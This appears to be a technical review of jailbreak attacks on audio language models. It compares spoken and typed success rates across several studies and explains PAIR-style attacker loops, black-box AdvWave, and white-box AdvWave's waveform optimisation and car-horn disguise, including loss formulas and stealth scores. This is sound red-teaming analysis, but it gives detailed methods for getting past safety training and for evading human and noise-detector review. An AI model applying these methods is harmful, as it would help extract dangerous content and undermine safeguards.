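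| Attack | All 12 models (%) | Ten open models (%) | Two commercial models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17.0 → 21.5 | 20.0 → 24.9 | 2.5 → 4.5 |
| DeepInception | 36.8 → 21.8 | 42.4 → 20.5 | 8.5 → 28.3 |
| DAN | 33.2 → 22.8 | 38.5 → 19.6 | 6.5 → 39.1 |
| ICA (any of 3 versions) | 15.6 → 42.3 | 18.8 → 43.7 | 0.0 → 35.0 |
| PAP (any of 40 versions) | 86.3 → 90.4 | 88.3 → 91.8 | 76.0 → 83.3 |

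PAP succeeded on at least 82.9% of spoken requests on every model, and it did better spoken than typed on 11 of the 12 models. DeepInception and DAN are exceptions to the general conclusion because their success rates on the open models roughly halved in speech. The average over all 12 models understates this drop because the rates rose on the two commercial models.

Song and colleagues also found that spoken jailbreaks often work. They collected 1,495 text jailbreaks from research papers, online forums and automatic tools, keeping only those that had got past the safety filters of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4. Google's software read them aloud in 118 voices. The success rate was 55.2% for Qwen2-Audio, 54.8% for Gemini and 19.0% for GPT-4o, each about 10 to 13 percentage points lower than for the typed versions. LLaMA-Omni went from 67.7% typed to 85.2% spoken. (A second table in the paper gives somewhat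 different averages for the spoken prompts, such as 23.5% for GPT-4o.)

Song and colleagues read these results as a sign that the models are about equally safe in text and speech. However, they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. This includes cases where a model receives only the first 30 seconds of a role-play prompt and harmlessly continues the story, so their method would miss many of the failed jailbreaks that Chen and colleagues describe.

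### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. On SpeechGPT, which both teams tested, Peng and colleagues' results support those of Chen and colleagues. DeepInception fell from 73.6% typed to 13.8% spoken, DAN from 69.9% to 1.2% and ICA from 33.1% to zero. DAN also fell from 83.3% to 8.5% on SALMONN, which Chen and colleagues did not include in this comparison. The large increases are on other models, especially Gemini-2.0, where DAN rose from 12.2% to 72.4%.

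If Gemini accepts longer recordings than the open models do, that could explain why long spoken prompts work on it at all, but not why they work so much better than typed ones. Gemini's ICA results are even stranger, with success rates of 1.2% with one example, 65.9% with two and 0.4% with three. Length cannot be the cause, because success rose and then fell as the prompts got longer.

Prompt length probably explains much of the difference between attacks. PAP rewrites the request in ordinary sentences, so it has no gibberish to mispronounce and needs no long story or worked examples. JALMBench's SpeechGPT results suggest that such prompts are short enough to fit, since PAP succeeded on 93.1% of spoken requests while the three longer attacks mostly failed. Length may also explain why DAN performed about as well spoken (26.0%) as typed (27.6%) on Qwen2-Audio. Peng and colleagues drew a single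 DAN template at random from a collection of more than 1,400. DAN prompts in Chen and colleagues' test averaged 56 seconds, with a standard deviation of 18, so some templates may well fit within Whisper's limit.

PAP also had more chances to succeed. Peng and colleagues needed an average of 12.7 versions to succeed, so a single persuasive prompt would have done much worse than 90.4%. Chen and colleagues allowed ten attempts but used the same recording each time, whereas 40 different wordings give an attacker 40 chances to find one that the model interprets correctly and doesn't refuse. The typed versions of PAP had the same 40 chances, so the comparison of 86.3% with 90.4% is fair in that respect. But because both figures are so close to 100%, the comparison could hide a large difference between text and speech on a single attempt.

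A fairer test would give each attack the same number of attempts and include versions of DeepInception and DAN short enough for every model's audio limit. If those versions worked as well in speech as in text, length would be the main cause of the earlier failures. If they still failed, the model would have to be processing the spoken words differently from the written ones.

The results for SpeechGPT also conflict, and nothing above explains why. Song and colleagues report that 94.5% of its responses to spoken jailbreaks contained no refusal phrase, and GPT-4o judged that 84.9% violated OpenAI's usage policies. Chen and colleagues found success rates of at most 4% for jailbreaks in ordinary language, and Kang and colleagues found 0.1% for AutoDAN. SpeechGPT tends to repeat the request, which may have inflated Song and colleagues' count of policy violations, since a repeated jailbreak can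 contain prohibited material without helping the attacker. The responses scored only 2.2 out of 5 for relevance, which fits that explanation. But repetition doesn't explain why refusal phrases were almost always absent in Song and colleagues' test and almost always present in Kang and colleagues'.

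## How does a PAIR-style attack work in speech?

In a PAIR-style attack on an audio language model, an attacker model writes a jailbreak, a synthetic voice reads it to the target, and the attacker model uses the result to write another. PAP, the persuasion attack, also tries many wordings of each request, but GPT-4 writes all 40 before the target receives any of them, so later wordings aren't based on how earlier ones failed.

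### The original text attack

Chao, Robey and colleagues designed PAIR to avoid the drawbacks of two older kinds of jailbreak (*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, 2023). People can write jailbreaks in ordinary language, but this takes time and ingenuity. GCG is automated, but it needs the model's weights and about 256,000 queries per request, and it produces gibberish. PAIR writes readable prompts automatically and only has to send them to the target and read the responses.

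The attack involves an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker's instructions contain the harmful request and ask for a prompt that would make the target fulfil it. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt $P_k$, using the history $C_{k-1}$ of earlier failures.
2. The target answers with a response $R_k$. It receives only the new prompt, so every attempt looks like the start of a fresh conversation.
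3. The judge gives the pair a score $S_k$, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If the score is 0, the program adds the prompt, response and score to the history, and the attacker tries again.

In symbols,

$$P_k \sim q_A(C_{k-1}), \quad R_k \sim q_T(P_k), \quad S_k = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P_k, R_k), \quad C_k = C_{k-1} + [P_k, R_k, S_k]$$

where $q_A$ and $q_T$ are the probability distributions from which the attacker and target sample their text. The loop stops at the first score of 1 or after $K$ rounds.

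With each prompt, the attacker also writes a short assessment of how to improve on the previous one. When Chao and colleagues removed this step, the success rate against Vicuna-13B fell from 93% to 87%. Removing the sample prompts from the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%. The default set-up appears to be the same one that scored 88% in the main experiment, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The instructions come in three versions, built around role-play, logical argument and endorsement by an authority. Role-play was the most effective, accounting for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna.

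PAIR relies more on starting new conversations than on refining prompts within one. For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations with the attacker, each at most three rounds long, for a maximum of 90 queries. Jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second round. The success rate dropped in conversations of more than 50 rounds because the attacker kept repeating itself.

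The choice of judge matters more in a loop than in a single test, because a false alarm ends the search and counts as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdict most often (88%), but it labelled 16% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, which mislabelled only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. If those false alarms were random, 90 attempts would almost certainly produce one. Yet PAIR's success rate against Claude 2 was 0%, so Llama Guard's false alarms probably occur on borderline responses and rarely on plain refusals.

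On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It succeeded only 4% of the time against Llama 2, and 3% and 0% against the two Claude models. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. All the targets were text models from 2023 and early 2024.

### Adding a voice

The spoken version puts text-to-speech software between the attacker and the target:

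$$a_k = \mathrm{TTS}(P_k), \qquad R_k \sim q_M(a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the recording and $M$ is the audio language model. The attacker still writes text and the judge still reads text, so if the target answers only in speech, a recogniser has to transcribe the answer first. Often the model returns a written answer with the spoken one, so no transcription is needed. Kang and colleagues gave their judge the written answer because they found audio models too imprecise to judge the spoken one. They report that the written and spoken answers generally match.

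Each round produces a completely new recording. White-box AdvWave, in contrast, keeps adjusting one sound.

Prompts of this kind, like PAP's, should still work when read aloud because they consist of ordinary sentences and don't depend on exact wording. If a model misses one word of a story about a novelist, the rest of the story still provides the fictional setting.

Two experiments by Chao and colleagues, designed to test defences for text models, support this explanation. In the first, a filter blocked any prompt harder to predict than the least predictable plain request. GCG's success rate against Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%, so most of PAIR's prompts must read fairly naturally. The second used SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt (ten in this test) and randomly changes some of the characters in each (here 10%), which is a crude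 stand-in for mishearing. GCG's success rate fell to 5%. PAIR's prompts withstood the changes better, but their success rate still fell by more than half, to 39%.

The prompts may be too long for Whisper's 30-second limit, which allows about 75 words at 150 words a minute. The instructions that Peng and colleagues gave their rewriting model, which closely follow those of Kang and colleagues, set no length limit and don't mention that a voice will read the prompt aloud. The longer of their two sample prompts is about 90 words with a typical request inserted, and would take about 37 seconds to read. But the request is in the middle, so a model that processes only the first 30 seconds would still receive it and miss only the closing reassurances.

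### What the attacker's history leaves out

In the text attack, the history records exactly what the target received, but in the spoken version it records what the attacker wrote, which may differ from what the target could make out. If the target mishears a euphemism, the history will still contain the original word. Text-to-speech software also drops quotation marks, capitals and layout. One technique Kang and colleagues suggest to their rewriting model is to demand that the answer begin with a set phrase. Without quotation marks, the target may not be able to tell where that phrase ends.

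A low score can then have several causes. On the five-point scale that Peng and colleagues use, a refusal scores 1 and a vague, general answer scores 2. A target that misunderstood the prompt could receive either score. After a refusal, a more elaborate disguise might work better, but after a misunderstanding the attacker should probably use fewer and plainer words. PAIR's attacker can read the target's response to see which happened. Peng and colleagues say they give their rewriting model the earlier prompts and evaluations, but they don't mention the responses. Their judge writes an analysis before scoring, and if the history includes it, the rewriting model has some indication of what went wrong.

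Spoken jailbreaks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their wording. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined failed spoken jailbreaks of Qwen2.5-Omni and found that only 13.1% were refusals. In the other failures, the model stopped far too early, repeated a sentence or two indefinitely, or did both. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these failures from refusals, so a rewriting model that sees only the score would probably use its next attempts to try to overcome a refusal that never happened.

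### Two attacks called AdvWave

Kang and colleagues introduced both white-box and black-box AdvWave in a December 2024 preprint. They designed the black-box version for targets whose weights are secret. It runs a loop like PAIR's and uses OpenAI's text-to-speech software to speak the prompts. They cite PAIR as one of several ways to do the same thing in text, and like PAIR, they ask their rewriting model for an assessment and a new prompt.

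Elsewhere, the preprint lists PAIR among the text attacks it calls ineffective against audio language models. But the main reason it gives is that gradients are lost in discrete encoders, and PAIR uses no gradients. The preprint's own results suggest that PAIR's method works well in speech, provided that the target receives each attempt as audio and the attacker can respond to the result.

The black-box and white-box versions are both called AdvWave. When Peng and colleagues call AdvWave the strongest attack in JALMBench, with an average success rate of 96.2%, they mean the black-box version. They preferred it because it did better, averaging 93.3% compared with 81.2% for the white-box version on LLaMA-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, the three models on which they report both.

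But Peng and colleagues interpret the 96.2% as if it came from the white-box version. They write that safety training on text often fails under "direct signal-level manipulations" and that AdvWave exposes a gap in the models' "perceptual robustness". Black-box AdvWave changes only the words, so an accurate transcript of its prompts would probably work against a cascaded model too. The result shows that these models are easy to jailbreak with new wordings, but those wordings could work equally well when typed.

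### How often black-box AdvWave succeeds

Kang and colleagues tested black-box AdvWave on GPT-4o's speech interface with 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. The table compares AdvWave with the plain requests and with AutoDAN, the text attack that evolves readable prompts.

| Spoken input to GPT-4o | Judged harmful and on topic (%) | No stock refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.2 | 16.4 |
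| AutoDAN | 47.0 | 50.3 |
| Black-box AdvWave | 99.4 | 89.1 |

The 99.4% figure is 328 of the 330 requests. Oddly, the refusal-phrase rule gives a lower figure than the judge for black-box AdvWave, although it gives the higher figure in the other two rows. The judge must have counted at least 34 responses as harmful even though they contained a refusal phrase. A character in a role-play might have said "I'm sorry", or GPT-4o might have apologised before complying. The judge may also have been too ready to label responses harmful.

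The comparison with AutoDAN is uneven, because Kang and colleagues optimised AutoDAN's prompts on text models and then played them to GPT-4o. Black-box AdvWave had up to 30 attempts on each request, with feedback from GPT-4o's own responses. Even without feedback, 30 independent attempts with a 16% chance each would succeed about as often:

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^{30} \approx 0.995$$

Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others. But most of PAIR's jailbreaks came in the first two rounds, so repeated tries may also explain much of the spoken loop's success. Testing a loop that rewrites the request 30 times without using any scores would show how much the feedback contributes.

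Peng and colleagues ran the attack on all 12 models in JALMBench, using GPT-4o to rewrite each request for up to 30 rounds. Successful attacks took an average of 4.3 rounds, compared with 12.7 attempts for PAP. The success rate was 91.1% on GPT-4o-Audio, 95.1% on Gemini-2.0 and 100.0% on LLaMA-Omni. Black-box AdvWave beat the spoken PAP prompts on every model except SpeechGPT, where it reached 83.3% and PAP 93.1%, possibly because GPT-4o often wrote prompts longer than the roughly 18 seconds of audio that SpeechGPT accepts.

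GPT-4o was also the judge, with the same scoring instructions inside the loop as in the rest of the benchmark. If it wrongly scores a harmless response as a jailbreak, the loop stops and the error counts as a success. Such errors seem to be rare, since human reviewers checked 180 responses from across the benchmark and disagreed with GPT-4o's scores on only three. However, that sample mixes eight attacks with plain requests, and errors could be more common in this attack because the loop continues until GPT-4o scores a response as a jailbreak.

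Peng and colleagues also found that attacks with success rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds per request, which they consider impractical in the real world. That is true for a third party trying to interrupt a live conversation, but a wait of a few minutes would hardly deter a user who wants the harmful answer.

Yu and colleagues repeated the attack with 30 rounds and an ordinary synthetic voice, as a baseline for their own work on expressive delivery. Their success rates on three lists of requests were lower:

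| Model | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 89.0 | 87.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.6 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.0 | 80.0 | 63.0 |

Qwen2.5-Omni tends to stop early or repeat itself, which probably explains some of its lower scores. For GPT-4o, the drop from 99.4% to less than 90% could come from the requests, the judge or the model version. A more expressive voice raised the success rate in eight of the nine combinations.

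These results all come from models from 2023 to early 2025 and may not hold for later ones. The text version of PAIR had success rates ranging from 0% to 88% on models in use at the same time, so success against one generation of models doesn't reliably predict success against the next.

### What does the audio add?

None of these three studies shows how much black-box AdvWave's success depends on speech. They compare it with plain requests and other attacks, but not with the same refined prompts in typed form. If the prompts that succeeded in speech worked just as well when typed into the same model, speech would only be a way of delivering them.

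Retyping the successful prompts would not be quite a fair test, because the loop selected them for working in speech. Some may have succeeded by luck and would fail on a second attempt in either form. A better experiment would run one loop against the spoken interface and another against the typed one, with the same number of rounds, then resubmit the prompts from both loops in both forms. This would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of searching for prompts that suit it.

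PAIR's 48% on GPT-4 and black-box AdvWave's 99.4% on GPT-4o aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different targets, requests, rewriting models and judges.

The closest evidence comes from prompts without iterative refinement. In JALMBench, speech added 4.5 percentage points to the average success rate of plain requests and 4.1 points to that of PAP, although PAP was already near its ceiling. Black-box AdvWave's average was 74.7 points higher than that of plain spoken requests. If speech helps refined prompts about as much as unrefined ones, nearly all of that increase comes from the new wording and the repeated attempts.

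Yu and colleagues compared text and speech more directly using DeepInception, an attack that wraps a request in nested stories. They submitted the same prompts as text and in a neutral synthetic voice.

| Model | AdvBench, typed → spoken (%) | JailbreakBench, typed → spoken (%) | MaliciousInstruct, typed → spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4 → 48.1 | 40.0 → 47.3 | 43.0 → 49.0 |
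| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 88.0 | 73.0 → 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9 → 56.2 | 76.7 → 62.3 | 93.0 → 66.0 |

Speech made the attack slightly more successful on GPT-4o, gave mixed results on Gemini and made it much less successful on Qwen2.5-Omni. These figures are not very stable, though, because another table in the paper gives 88.0% for Gemini and 80.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni on what should be the same spoken AdvBench prompts. With those numbers, speech helps slightly on Gemini, and the drop on Qwen2.5-Omni shrinks from 43 points to 19.

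Two smaller checks found almost no difference between typed and spoken prompts. When people recorded 20 of the prompts, the success rate on GPT-4o was 50% typed and 45% spoken, and on Gemini it was 60% for both. With 50 prompts in a voice from Google's software, the rate on GPT-4o was 46% typed and 44% spoken, and on Gemini it was 76% for both. In each check, GPT-4o's typed and spoken results differed by one prompt.

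Yu and colleagues conclude that audio language models are systematically more susceptible to harmful instructions in speech, but their data only weakly support this for a neutral voice. Peng and colleagues found a much larger effect with DeepInception on GPT-4o-Audio, where the success rate rose from 2.0% typed to 24.8% spoken. This may be because OpenAI had trained the model to refuse the typed form of a well-known template. If so, a loop that writes a new prompt for every request would gain less from switching to speech, because its typed prompts would also be unfamiliar to the model.

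On Qwen2.5-Omni, speech may even make attacks less effective. DeepInception, a fixed template, succeeded on 98.9% of the AdvBench requests when typed. Black-box AdvWave, with 30 rounds of rewriting for each request, succeeded on only 70.0% in speech.

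## How does AdvWave optimise a waveform?

White-box AdvWave leaves the spoken request unchanged and appends a short sound, which it adjusts until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen agreeable phrase. Kang and colleagues left the black-box attack out of the revised preprint they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, so a reference to the conference paper should mean the white-box attack.

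Peri and colleagues had already used gradients to attack audio language models in May 2024, so the AdvWave conference paper goes too far in calling AdvWave the first white-box jailbreak framework for such models. AdvWave's more distinctive contributions are a method for models with discrete encoders, an automatic choice of target answer and a way to make the added sound resemble everyday noise.

### Where the gradient stops

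Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the answer through the language model and the encoder to the waveform, multiplying together the effect of each step on the next. If small changes have no effect at one step, the product is zero, and the attacker can't use it to tell how to change the waveform.

SpeechGPT's discrete encoder contains such a step, because it replaces the vector $v$ for each frame (a short stretch of sound) with the number of the nearest cluster centre:

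$$I(v) = \arg\min_{i \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert v - c_i \rVert^2$$

Here $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the cluster centres. Suppose each vector were a single number and there were only three centres, at 0, 1 and 4. A frame with the value 0.4 is nearest to 0. If the attacker raises the value to 0.45, the frame is still nearest to 0, so the language model receives the same token and gives the same answer. The token changes at 0.5. The derivative is zero on either side of 0.5 and doesn't exist at 0.5 itself.

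Kang and colleagues call this problem gradient shattering. In their abstract, they describe it as a general problem for audio language models, but of their three target models, only SpeechGPT has it. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni have continuous encoders, so their gradients reach the waveform without interruption.

### Choosing the audio tokens

AdvWave gets around the blocked step by splitting the problem in two. The first phase ignores the waveform and searches for a sequence of audio tokens that would make the target answer likely if the language model received it after the request:

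$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in (V')^m} \mathcal{L}\left(M(q \,\|\, s),\, y\right)$$

Here $q$ is now the request as a sequence of audio tokens, $s$ is a suffix of $m$ further tokens, $V'$ is the set of audio tokens and $y$ is the target opening. This is the same problem GCG solves for text, with audio tokens in place of text tokens. The attack does not change any typed instruction the model also receives, such as one to answer the question in the recording.

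The tokens are still discrete, but the blocked step no longer matters because the search takes place after it. The language model first converts every token into a vector, and gradients with respect to those vectors can indicate which tokens are worth swapping, which is how GCG uses them. Kang and colleagues cite GCG as a precedent for the suffix but don't describe their own search procedure.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is cross-entropy, which is usually an average over the $T$ tokens of the target:

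$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, q \,\|\, s\right)$$

Kang and colleagues stop after 3,000 steps, or earlier if the loss falls below 0.1. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, 0.1 means the model gives each token of the opening a probability of about 90% ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$). A 15-token opening would then have a probability of about 22% as a whole, so a model that samples at random would often depart from it, while one that always picks the most probable token would produce it every time.

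AdvWave changes only the suffix, partly to avoid false successes. If the search could also alter the tokens of the request, it might turn a harmful question into a harmless one, which the model would answer without a jailbreak.

### Shaping a sound that produces those tokens

The second phase searches for a waveform that the encoder converts to the chosen tokens. It no longer needs the language model, because it only has to make each frame nearest to the right cluster centre. The choice of nearest centre provides no usable gradient, so the optimisation uses the distances to the centres, which change smoothly as the waveform changes.

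Kang and colleagues measure the mismatch with an alignment loss, which the preprint calls a retention loss. It is a form of triplet loss, which compares a point's distance to the right answer with its distance to a wrong one. In the notation used here, the published formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{j} \max\left(\lVert v_j - c_{s_j}\rVert^2 - \max_{i \neq s_j} \lVert v_j - c_i\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\right)$$

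where $v_j$ is the vector for frame $j$, $c_{s_j}$ is the centre it should be nearest to, and $\alpha$ is a safety margin, which they set to 1.

The inner maximum appears to be a mistake. It picks the competing centre that is farthest from the frame, but a frame gets the wrong token when the nearest competitor is closer than the target. In the toy example, suppose the target is the centre at 1 and the frame has the value 0.4. The squared distance to the target is 0.36. The squared distances to the two competitors are 0.16 and 12.96. The published formula gives

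$$\max(0.36 - 12.96 + 1,\; 0) = 0$$

so the loss reports a perfect match, although the frame encodes to the centre at 0. Subtracting the smallest competing distance instead gives

$$\max(0.36 - 0.16 + 1,\; 0) = 1.2$$

The table extends the example to other frame values. It also includes a mean-square loss (the squared distance to the target), which Kang and colleagues tried as an alternative.

| Frame value | Nearest centre (target is 1) | Mean-square loss | Published formula | With the smallest distance |
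|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.0 |

With these three centres and this target, the published formula gives zero for every frame value, so it could not guide the search. If the formula uses the smallest distance instead, the loss falls as the frame value rises from 0.4, which moves the frame towards the right centre. The loss reaches zero at 1.0, past the boundary at 0.5, because the margin requires the frame to be clearly nearer to the target than to any other centre.

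The preprint and the conference paper give the same formula, and neither links to code that would show which version the experiments used. They most likely used the version with the smallest distance, because Kang and colleagues report that the triplet loss worked much better than the mean-square loss. That would be hard to believe if the triplet loss were zero nearly everywhere.

The toy example also suggests why a triplet loss might work better. The frames at 0.4 and 1.6 have the same mean-square loss, although only the first has the wrong token. The mean-square loss still pulls the second frame towards its centre, which can disturb other frames that are still wrong. The triplet loss with the smallest distance does not move the second frame.

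With a margin of 1, any frame that has the wrong token adds at least 1 to this version of the loss, so if the second phase stops early because its loss has fallen below 0.1, every token in the suffix must be right. A search that runs for all 3,000 steps may still end with some tokens wrong. The first phase chooses tokens without checking whether any sound can produce them in that order. The encoder also computes each frame's vector partly from the surrounding sound, so correcting one frame can make neighbouring frames wrong. Kang and colleagues don't report how often the finished sound reproduced the whole sequence.

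The formulas also leave out SpeechGPT's merging of identical neighbouring tokens. Merging may make the second phase easier, since a token could occupy one frame or several, as long as the order is right.

### A target that suits the model

Both phases depend on the target opening $y$. If the model would hardly ever write it, even in reply to a harmless request, the search may never make it likely. Kang and colleagues found that the optimisation often stalled for this reason. Which openings are likely depends on the model and the form of the request. SpeechGPT tends to repeat a request before answering it, while Qwen2-Audio usually answers straight away, and a model begins an email differently from a tutorial.

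AdvWave therefore sets a separate target opening for each combination of request and model. GPT-4o first rewrites the harmful request as a harmless one of the same form, for instance by replacing a bomb with a cake. Text-to-speech software reads the harmless version aloud, and the model under attack answers it. GPT-4o then examines how such answers begin and writes a similar opening for the original request. This opening commits the model to giving harmful instructions but does not contain any.

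For a request about breaking into a government database, SpeechGPT's target introduces a list of strategies, Qwen2-Audio's restates the request and introduces several key steps, and LLaMA-Omni's begins with a remark that the task can be complex. Some targets are less agreeable in tone, such as one for Qwen2-Audio that describes the activity as dangerous and unlawful before offering a guide to it.

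To test the adaptive targets, Kang and colleagues reran the attack with the fixed target "Sure!" for every request and model. The adaptive targets gave higher success rates on all three models. The charts print no values, but their vertical axes start at 30% for SpeechGPT, 70% for Qwen2-Audio and 55% for LLaMA-Omni. If every bar is visible, the fixed target's success rates were above those figures, so the adaptive targets added at most about 30 percentage points on SpeechGPT, 18 on Qwen2-Audio and 20 on LLaMA-Omni.

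Most of the adaptive targets name the subject and announce the steps to come, whereas "Sure!" is a single word after which a model can still refuse. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the target being longer and more specific, rather than from its style. A fixed template that restates each request would be a better baseline, because it would separate the benefit of committing the model to the subject from the benefit of imitating its usual style.

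### A suffix that resembles a car horn

Kang and colleagues say that without any constraint, the optimised audio often sounds "screechy". They worry that human reviewers would notice this or a noise detector would flag it, much as a text filter can easily catch GCG's gibberish.

Earlier attacks on speech recognisers hid the perturbation by keeping it quiet. Kang and colleagues object that even small changes can alter syllables and therefore the meaning of a request. Peri and colleagues succeeded with changes to the speech itself, so the problem is avoidable, at least on their models. AdvWave instead puts all its changes in the suffix and steers it towards a familiar city noise, by default a car horn. The alternatives are a dog bark and the hum of an air conditioner.

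The steering comes from a classifier. Kang and colleagues use Qwen2-Audio for this, asking it whether a recording is simply the chosen noise. The less confidently it agrees, the larger the stealth loss. For a discrete model, the second phase then becomes

$$b^* = \arg\min_{b}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}$$

where $b$ is the appended sound and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the disguise receives. The formula in the paper passes the entire recording to the classifier, but its question only makes sense for the suffix, since a recording that contains speech can't be simply a car horn. The paper doesn't give the value of $\lambda$ or the length of the suffix, both of which another team would need to reproduce the results.

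A classifier's label may not match what people hear. Adversarial attacks on classifiers work because gradient methods are good at finding inputs that a neural network labels confidently but wrongly. Lowering the stealth loss could therefore produce a sound that Qwen2-Audio labels a car horn but that people wouldn't recognise as one.

Kang and colleagues tested the disguise by running the attack on Qwen2-Audio with and without the stealth loss. For all three noises, the loss improved their stealth score and left the success rate about the same. This suggests that many different sounds can jailbreak the model and that some of them resemble ordinary noise. But Qwen2-Audio was both the target and the classifier, and it has a continuous encoder. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on SpeechGPT, where the sound also has to match a fixed sequence of tokens, which leaves less room for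 disguise.

### The single-phase version

When the encoder is continuous, AdvWave needs no intermediate tokens and can adjust the waveform directly:

$$\min_{b}\; \mathcal{L}\left(M(a \,\|\, b),\, y\right) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}}$$

Here $a$ is the recording of the request. AdvWave perturbs only the end of the recording and, apart from the stealth loss and the choice of target, uses the usual white-box method.

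The paper is inconsistent about this version. It refers readers to the second-phase formula, but that formula includes the alignment loss, which can't be computed without target tokens. The formula above, which appears earlier in the paper, does fit. The paper also attributes a successful attack on Qwen2-Audio to the two-phase method, although that model has no audio tokeniser and so, by the paper's account, doesn't need two phases.

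The evidence for the two-phase method therefore comes from SpeechGPT alone. Kang and colleagues don't compare it with a simpler way around the blocked gradient, such as the straight-through estimator. This common approach keeps the rounding when computing the answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. The SpeechGPT result shows that two phases can work, but not that they work better than the alternatives.

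### Results on 520 requests

Kang and colleagues tested AdvWave and three attacks transferred from text on the same 520 spoken requests, using the same language model as judge. The table compares white-box AdvWave with the plain spoken requests and with the most successful text-transferred attack on each model.

| Model | Encoder | Plain request (%) | Best text-transferred attack (%) | White-box AdvWave (%) |
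|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 5.3 | 17.0 (GCG) | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 1.5 | 72.3 (AutoDAN) | 88.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous | 52.3 | 54.6 (GCG) | 75.1 |
| Average | | 19.7 | 48.0 | 74.6 |

The abstract's claim of a 40% higher average success rate matches AdvWave's lead over AutoDAN, which is about 42 percentage points (74.6% against 32.2%). AutoDAN has the best average of the three text attacks, but it failed almost completely on SpeechGPT. Compared with the best text attack for each model, AdvWave's lead is about 27 points.

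Much of that advantage may come from access to the target model's weights, which AdvWave used to optimise a separate sound for every request. The text attacks used other language models and received no feedback from the audio system. The table shows how much an attacker can gain from the weights, but it is not a fair comparison of audio and text methods.

A more informative control would append an ordinary recording of a car horn to each request, at the same volume and length. Yang and colleagues found that random noise can change whether a model refuses a typed question, so some of AdvWave's effect might come from adding any sound at all. Extra sound alone is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 1.5% to 88.4% on Qwen2-Audio, but Kang and colleagues report no test that would measure its effect.

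SpeechGPT was the hardest of the three models to attack. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its extensive instruction tuning, but SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to more of the plain requests than Qwen2-Audio did, so its training doesn't seem to have made it generally more cautious. Its discrete encoder may also contribute. An attack on SpeechGPT can fail because the search finds no suitable token sequence or because no sound reproduces the sequence, whereas an attack on Qwen2-Audio can change the vectors directly. Feeding the chosen tokens straight into SpeechGPT's language model could show which phase fails. If the success rate were much higher than 60.3%, the second phase would be the weak point.

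On LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave seems to do something other than overcome refusal. The model gave no stock refusal phrase in 92.8% of its responses to plain requests, yet the judge rated only 52.3% of the responses harmful and relevant. AdvWave raised the share without a refusal phrase only to 98.1%, but it raised the share rated harmful and relevant to 75.1%. Most of that increase must come from requests that the model already answered without a refusal phrase. The target openings may have helped by making the model restate the request, which would keep it on the subject.

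Kang and colleagues also describe a successful attack on Qwen2-Audio, which had refused a plain request for a plan to break into a government database. When an optimised car horn sound was appended to the request, the model began its answer with the exact target opening and went on to list ten steps. The steps are broad headings about research, planning and avoiding detection, with almost no technical content. The attack overcame the model's refusal, but the answer would be of little use to somebody planning a real intrusion.

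### How well does the attack hide?

The abstract claims that people can't tell the adversarial audio from natural sounds; in the words of Kang and colleagues, it is "indistinguishable from natural sounds". They base this on a stealth score that averages three parts:

$$S_{\text{stealth}} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\text{NSR}}{20}\right) + \frac{\cos + 1}{2} + S_{\text{human}}\right]$$

NSR is the noise-to-signal ratio, and 20 is an upper limit that the team chose from experience. The second part uses the cosine similarity between the mel-spectrograms of the original and altered recordings. The third is a human rating from 0 (obviously manipulated) to 1 (just like natural background noise). An unchanged recording scores 1 overall.

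White-box AdvWave scored 0.723 on SpeechGPT, 0.712 on Qwen2-Audio and 0.704 on LLaMA-Omni. The attacks transferred from text averaged lower, with BEAST at 0.470, GCG at 0.436 and AutoDAN at 0.270.

These totals say little about what people heard, because the paper doesn't report the three parts separately. Each part can be at most 1, so an overall score of 0.712 is compatible with a human rating as low as 0.14:

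$$3 \times 0.712 - 1 - 1 = 0.136$$

The same score could equally come from a perfect human rating and mediocre values for the other two parts. The spectrogram part also favours AdvWave however natural the suffix sounds, because the request takes up much of the recording and is identical in both versions.

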